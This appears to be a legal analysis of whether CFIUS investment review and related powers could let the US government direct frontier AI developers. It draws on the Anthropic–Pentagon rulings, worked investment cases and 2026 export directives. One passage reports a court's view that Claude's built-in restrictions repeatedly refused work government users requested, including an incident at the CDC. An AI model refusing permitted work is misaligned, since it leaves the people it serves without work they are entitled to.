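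She found Hegseth's ban on business with contractors unlawful under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on reviewing agency decisions, because he had no authority to issue it. But she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the government had violated the separation of powers. A developer could try using the act to argue that CFIUS exceeded its statute, but could not use it against the President, because it does not cover presidential decisions.

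The D.C. Circuit took a very different view of the risk in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. In his view, this gave the Pentagon ample reason to doubt that Claude would work as needed.

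Judge Lin had discussed one of the refusals, which happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In her account, the incident looks like a routine customer complaint and is poor evidence that the special government version would fail in combat. Judge Katsas's point about the overseas operation is stronger, since a commander may reasonably worry about a supplier that disputes what a contract permits while the operation is going on.

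On speech, the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. In Reason's extract of the opinion, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Katsas notes that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding and that the Pentagon kept expanding their relationship anyway. The Pentagon acted only after the company refused the term.

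Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same dates. The restrictions had been in place for two years without alarming anyone, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. That statement both refused the term and criticized the government's position, so the dates cannot show which of the two prompted the punishment. The memo's complaint about the press and a ban that covered contractors' non-military dealings with Anthropic are harder to explain as a contract dispute.

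Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote the *Ralls* opinion, dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. She concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not reach the speech question. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the majority misread the statute by relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

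Both cases may continue. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal the San Francisco decision. In October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its other case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the judges to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

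### Which claims a developer could bring under section 721

| Claim | Against a presidential order | Against a CFIUS condition | What winning would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due process | Strong if the order reaches the developer's own property and CFIUS disclosed too little | Much the same | Evidence and a chance to respond, perhaps followed by the same decision |
| Action beyond the statute | Good on the text if the order directs the company, but a court may refuse to hear it | Strong if the condition has no link to the foreign investment | An end to the unlawful order or condition |
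| Taking of property | Weak for a lost investment, stronger for seized weights | Weak if the developer accepted the condition | Money |
| Retaliation for speech | Hard to prove, and a court may refuse to hear it | Hard to prove | An end to the retaliation |

The D.C. Circuit's Anthropic ruling let the Pentagon give notice after it had acted, but the statute in that case expressly allows delayed notice when the need is urgent. A section 721 case normally takes months, so in a due process challenge the government would struggle to explain why it had no time to notify the developer before the President's decision.

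The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for property it takes. A developer that loses an investor has probably lost an opportunity rather than property, and an investor that has to sell its shares is at least paid for them. A takings claim would be stronger if the government seized the developer's weights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this clause, and closely guarded weights would probably qualify. But the Court also held that a company that knowingly submits its secrets in return for a government benefit has not suffered a taking. CFIUS could make the same argument about a developer that agreed to share its weights to get a deal approved.

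Suppose a fund has owned 2% of a developer for three years, with a board observer, and CFIUS has never asked about the investment. A week after the developer's chief executive criticizes the President, CFIUS demands a filing and proposes conditions on how the company releases models. The timing would be good evidence of retaliation, particularly if nothing about the fund had changed.

The developer would have one advantage over Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit treated the Pentagon as a customer that did not have to keep buying from a supplier it distrusted. Under section 721 the government acts as a regulator interfering with a private investment, so it cannot defend itself by saying that it merely chose another product. But if the developer had publicly rejected CFIUS's terms, officials could say they were responding to the rejection and not to the criticism. The D.C. Circuit, which would also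 hear the developer's lawsuit, accepted a similar explanation from the Pentagon.

It is less clear that the court would hear a retaliation claim against the President. *Ralls* allowed a constitutional claim about procedure, and the judges stressed that they were not reviewing the decision itself. A retaliation claim would require the court to examine why the President made the decision. Judge Jackson had also dismissed Ralls's claim that Obama treated it unequally, and Ralls did not appeal that part either.

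Even a developer with a good claim may run out of time. Ralls won its appeal 22 months after Obama's order. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to suspend its exclusion while the case went on, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during an active conflict. A developer that needs a fund's $24 billion to pay for its next data center may accept CFIUS's terms long before a court can rule on whether they are lawful.

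## Could the steps add up to control of a frontier developer? Worked cases

How much the government can demand of a developer under section 721 depends mostly on what the foreign investor owns and can do. In each of the four invented cases below, the developer holds health data on millions of Americans through its chatbot, which makes it a TID US business. No investor is from an excepted state.

| Case | Foreign stake | What the government could compel | From whom | For how long |
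|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sovereign fund paid $6 billion for 2% of a $300 billion developer and gets only votes and financial reports | Information about the investment | Fund and developer | Until CFIUS has seen that it lacks jurisdiction |
| 2 | An electronics company paid $18 billion for 12% of a $150 billion developer, with one of nine board seats and technical briefings | Limits on access, or a sale of the stake | Investor and developer | Until CFIUS ends the limits or verifies the sale |
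| 3 | Two sovereign funds offer $25 billion of a $40 billion round that values the developer at $500 billion, and each wants a board observer | A pause in the deal and limits on access; much more if the developer consents | Funds and developer | About 90 days for each filing; an agreement lasts until CFIUS ends it |
| 4 | A foreign company owns all of a $20 billion developer | Approved directors, security rules, a sale, and a receiver if the owner stalls | Owner and developer | Until CFIUS verifies a sale |

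### Case 1: a sovereign fund with 2% and no rights

CFIUS has no transaction to review here. Officials can still ask for the shareholder agreement and any side letters. A clause in them that let the fund advise on how the company protects its users' data would be enough to make the stake reviewable. If they find no clause of that kind, CFIUS cannot set conditions, and the President has no covered transaction to suspend or prohibit.

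Suppose the President orders the fund to sell anyway, because the developer's chief executive has turned down a military contract. The fund might comply, since it could probably find a buyer and its government has other dealings with the United States. The developer would keep the $6 billion and could go on refusing the contract. If the fund challenged the order in court, it would argue that the bar on judicial review protects only actions against covered transactions, a point no appeals court has settled.

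The developer's main risk is accidentally giving CFIUS jurisdiction. If it later gives the fund a board observer seat as a courtesy, CFIUS can review the investment from then on.

### Case 2: a foreign company with 12%, a board seat and technical access

This developer also designs AI chips that are on the Commerce Control List, and the investor's engineers attend briefings on them. The purchase closed two years ago without a CFIUS filing. The parties did not have to file because the developer needs no license to export its chip technology to this investor. Either the board seat or the briefings gives CFIUS jurisdiction.

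Intelligence agencies then learn that the investor supplies a Chinese military contractor. This is probably enough for the President to find that the investor "might" do harm. CFIUS would normally offer terms first. The foreign director would have to leave the room when the board discussed unreleased products, the briefings would stop, and the developer would pay for an outside monitor. These terms would bind the developer as well as the investor, and the maximum fine for each breach would be at least $18 billion.

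If CFIUS decided that no terms would work, the President could order a sale. Past orders have allowed about three to six months for this. The developer might have to report weekly and open its computer systems to inspectors until CFIUS was satisfied that the investor had kept nothing. The developer could demand to see the unclassified evidence before any order that affected its own property.

None of this would change what the developer builds. The lawful terms would make the developer more independent by taking influence away from a shareholder.

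### Case 3: a developer that needs clearance to close a round

This developer spends $2.5 billion more a month than it earns and has $12 billion in the bank, which will last a little less than five months. The American investors in the round will pay only when the foreign funds do.

If the parties have to withdraw and refile once, they may wait 180 days for CFIUS. The developer would need $15 billion to last that long, $3 billion more than it has.

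Near the end of the first investigation, officials propose three terms:

- the funds' observers may not see model weights, training code or user data;
- for five years, the developer supplies defense agencies with its models "for any lawful purpose";
- the developer releases no new model until a government laboratory approves it.

CFIUS could probably impose the first term without the developer's consent. The other two terms have no evident link to funds that would each own 2.5%. The developer might win a lawsuit over those two terms, but Ralls waited 22 months for its appeal ruling, and the developer has less than two months of cash left.

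The developer could look for other investors. If American investors offered to replace the funds' $25 billion, but at a valuation of $400 billion, they would get 6.25% of the company instead of the 5% the funds would have got. The extra 1.25% would be worth about $5 billion. On purely financial grounds, the developer should accept CFIUS's terms only if they would cost it less than that. If nobody else can supply $25 billion in time, the developer would run out of money without the funds, so it would have reason to accept almost any terms.

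A better option is to change the deal so that the funds give up their observers and accept only votes and financial reports. Each fund would then be in the same position as the fund in Case 1, and CFIUS would lose jurisdiction. The parties could ask CFIUS to confirm this, which would give them safe harbor. G42 tried something similar when it switched to non-voting shares in Cerebras. But the funds may want the observers enough to abandon the deal if they can't have them.

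Of the four developers, this one might give the government the most say over its models, even though no foreigner would control it. It would do so by signing terms that a developer with two years of cash could refuse.

### Case 4: a developer wholly owned from abroad

A foreign company bought this developer in early 2024 without telling CFIUS. Section 721 applies because the company bought an existing American business rather than founding one.

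CFIUS can justify far more conditions here because the owner can give the developer orders. It might require government-approved American directors and have independent people cast the owner's votes. It could set a minimum research budget, since this owner could cut research. It could even require a government test before each release, to check that the owner had not told engineers to hide a back door in the model. Officials could use that test to hold back a model they suspected of having one. They could not justify holding back a model over the risk of misuse by ordinary users, since an American-owned model would carry the same risk.

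If the President ordered a sale and the owner stalled, a court could appoint a receiver, as one did for Jupiter Systems. The government's power would be greatest at this point, but temporary. Once an American company had bought the developer and CFIUS had verified the sale, section 721 would give officials no power over how the new owner ran it.

### Does the basis for conditions disappear when the investor leaves?

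Mostly, but the developer may have to wait for officials to agree.

The parties can abandon a deal before it closes, and CFIUS can then address only any risk the deal has already created. If they withdraw their filing and may refile, section 721, as published on GovInfo, requires CFIUS to set interim protections where appropriate, set a time for refiling and track the parties' actions in the meantime.

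After closing, the developer can buy back the shares if the investor will sell. A buyback removes the reason for most conditions, because a former shareholder has no board seat, votes or briefings to exploit. But if the electronics company in Case 2 had copied chip designs, that risk would remain, and CFIUS could still demand proof that the company had destroyed the copies.

A mitigation agreement still binds the developer after the foreign investor leaves, until officials end it. Officials must review each agreement periodically, but Congress did not say how often. A developer whose investor has left could ask the D.C. Circuit to hold that officials had a duty to act. However, the judges would be reluctant to second-guess officials about whether a threat remained, and the developer would have to keep complying while it waited for a ruling.

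The government could also prepare for a buy-out by putting its demands in a separate document. If the developer in Case 3 signed an ordinary five-year Pentagon contract on the same day as its mitigation agreement, the contract would stay in force after the funds left because it would not depend on section 721.

Buying out an investor is also expensive. By the time the Case 3 developer wanted to buy out the funds, it would have spent their $25 billion on chips and electricity. If the developer's value had doubled, the funds' shares would cost about $50 billion.

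### The best case that section 721 opens a path to direction

A President who wanted to direct a developer could start with the factors that Congress told CFIUS to consider. These include American industry's capacity to meet defense needs and any other factor the President or the committee finds appropriate. Officials could argue that a leading developer's refusal to work for the military reduces that capacity. They could then link the refusal to the foreign investor by arguing that $25 billion from sovereign funds lets the developer manage without Pentagon contracts.

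No court can review the President's finding that this is a threat. Takiguchi cites legal scholars who think courts are far more lenient with a President who misuses a statute than with an agency that does.

The President could then prohibit the investment but reserve the authority to reconsider, as President Biden did with US Steel. The developer, short of money, would offer concessions. CFIUS can agree on "any" condition with "any party", so the concessions could include a golden share that lets the government veto releases, cuts to research and the ending of government contracts. The developer would have no reason to sue, because the deal would have saved it. If a foreign owner with full control refused to cooperate, a court could take that control away.

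Most of these steps have a precedent in the US Steel or Jupiter cases. But no President is known to have taken them against a developer whose foreign investors hold only small stakes.

### The best case against

Congress wrote section 721 to keep foreign buyers out. In *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment*, Abdelhady traces the law to complaints after the Fujitsu affair that the government had no power to "enjoin a foreigner from making an American investment". The statute still reflects that purpose, since it lets the President suspend or prohibit a transaction and lets CFIUS reduce risks that result from it.

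The argument that foreign money makes a developer too independent fails this test, because American money would make it just as independent. Any danger would come from the developer being well funded. The sovereign funds would add a risk of their own only if they could use their money to influence the company.

Courts may also be reluctant to read so much power into broad wording. Under the major questions doctrine, they expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive branch a power of great economic or political importance. According to NDU Press (2025), the National Defense University's publisher, some of the Defense Production Act's wording is vulnerable to this doctrine. A developer could raise the doctrine against a CFIUS condition in the D.C. Circuit, where the bar on reviewing presidential decisions would not apply.

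The developer must still consent to a golden share, because a fund with a 2.5% stake cannot agree to one on the developer's behalf.

Where the foreign stake is small, the better reading of the law is that these steps could not add up to control of a frontier developer. The argument that they could is mainly a plausible account of bargaining, and it depends on the developer needing the foreign investment and on nobody going to court.

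### Where the orders fit in Justice Jackson's categories

Justice Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown* describes three situations. The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends heavily on circumstances. If the President acts against the will of Congress, the action is lawful only if the Constitution gives the President a power that Congress cannot take away.

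An order making the electronics company in Case 2 sell its 12% stake belongs in the first category, because Congress authorized this kind of order and the President has evidence about this investor.

A pretextual order is harder to classify, because a President can do something lawful for a bad reason. Suppose the President ordered the same sale to punish the developer's chief executive for a speech. The order would still prohibit a covered transaction, so it would look like a first-category order. The developer would have to prove retaliation to a court that might refuse to hear the claim.

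An order that cited the 12% stake and told the developer to train a targeting model would most likely fall into the third category. Congress chose which powers to give the President over foreign investments, and running the company is not one of them. Congress has written broader statutes when it wanted to. EBSCO's *Wartime seizure power and the Supreme Court* counts more than fifty wartime seizures of property under acts of Congress.

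The government's best reply is subsection (i) of section 721, which preserves "any other authority of the President" under the Constitution. The government could argue that Congress left the question open and that the order belongs in the zone of twilight. But the clause only preserves powers the President already has, and the Supreme Court rejected Truman's claim that he had such powers as chief executive and commander in chief.

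A President would probably avoid this debate by calling the order a section 721 action. A court might then treat the dispute as a statutory question it may not review, so a developer could be right that the order is not a section 721 action and still get no remedy.

### What officials used in 2026 instead

Officials put pressure on AI developers in several other ways in 2026, none of which required a foreign shareholder.

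| Tool | What it could reach that section 721 could not | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Title I of the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use on Anthropic | The terms on which an American company supplies its existing models | Doubtful authority to demand a new model |
| The June export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A model already on sale, within hours | Could restrict access but not order new work |
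| Proposed government stakes in developers | A share of profits, and possibly votes, with no security risk to prove | Needs the developers' agreement or new legislation |

*The Defense Production Act threat.* In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) assumes that Hegseth's February threat against the company referred to Title I of the Act, and distinguishes two demands the government might have made.

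The first was the existing model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and Title I lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could answer that it didn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government was asking for a new product. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording slightly favors the government.

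The second was a retrained model without the refusals Anthropic had built in, which looks much more like a new product. The regulations let companies reject orders for items they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment, if courts treat training choices as speech.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the act does not let the executive branch approve model releases and that Congress would have to grant that power. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government could use the act to claim so much computing power that no one else could train a frontier model, but concedes that lawyers dispute this.

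Title I orders can work fast. An Energy Department order had an oil pipeline pumping within days, for the first time in over a decade (Roosevelt Institute, 2026). But the pipeline's owner, Sable, evidently welcomed the order, since it went to court to argue that the order freed it from state law. The episode is therefore poor evidence that the government can use Title I to compel a company that refuses.

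Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behavior. CFIUS has a similar advantage over the developer in Case 3. Unlike CFIUS, the Pentagon could also threaten a developer with no foreign investment, but Anthropic still refused to comply.

*The June directive.* On June 12, Commerce ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards. According to HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not tell which users were American, so it turned the models off worldwide. Insurance Journal called the move the most significant official incursion ever into an AI company's operations.

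Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that set up a voluntary review of new models, lasting up to 30 days, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. The directive made the review look less voluntary, because a developer that declined the review now knew what Commerce could do.

CFIUS could not have done this, because it has no general power over a developer's customers and its reviews take weeks. But the directive could only restrict access, so Commerce could not have used it to make Anthropic build a model. Commerce lifted the directive after Anthropic worked with officials on their concerns. Anthropic did not sue, but Legion, a legal technology company, sued after its Canadian staff lost access.

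Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs CFIUS, took a leading part in the talks with Anthropic. A developer in similar talks while CFIUS was reviewing a foreign investment in it would find it hard to treat the talks and the review as unrelated. Clearance from CFIUS would not help either, because the safe harbor it provides leaves every other federal power intact.

*Government stakes.* In June, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that President Trump had confirmed talks about giving the public "pieces" of AI companies. Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that might pay dividends to American households. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI's Sam Altman was suggesting a 5% government stake in each leading developer, according to *OpenAI reportedly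 wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

A 5% stake in a $500 billion company would be worth $25 billion, but it would not by itself let the government direct the company. The government's influence would depend on the rights attached to its shares, just as a foreign fund's does. It could negotiate for a board seat or a veto without showing that any foreigner posed a risk. Under section 721, it would have to show such a risk first, and a share of profits would do little to reduce a security risk.

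### Whether writers on AI control consider CFIUS

Most of these authors do not. Rozenshtein never mentions the committee. LawAI, which gave it a low ranking, is an exception.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* also leaves out CFIUS. It predicts a gradual "soft nationalization" of American developers, starting with reporting and testing, then conditions on release, then classified work. The government would take formal ownership only if those measures failed or a crisis struck. The article describes the Fable 5 dispute as the first real test of who decides when a model is ready for release. The omission of CFIUS makes sense in this account, because the government would want these powers over every leading developer, whoever its shareholders were.

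The account closest to Case 3 is *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* by jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier developer. It does not mention CFIUS either. In its main scenario, a public fight with the government frightens investors, and the developer can no longer pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government rescues it in return for board seats. By then key researchers have left, and officials end up controlling a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

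A developer in that position might turn to a sovereign fund before accepting a rescue. CFIUS would then review the investment when the developer was least able to refuse terms. Officials who demanded too much might still lose what they wanted, because mitigation terms that bind the company cannot stop its researchers from leaving. jhallard expects this obstacle to shrink as developers automate more of their research and depend on fewer people.
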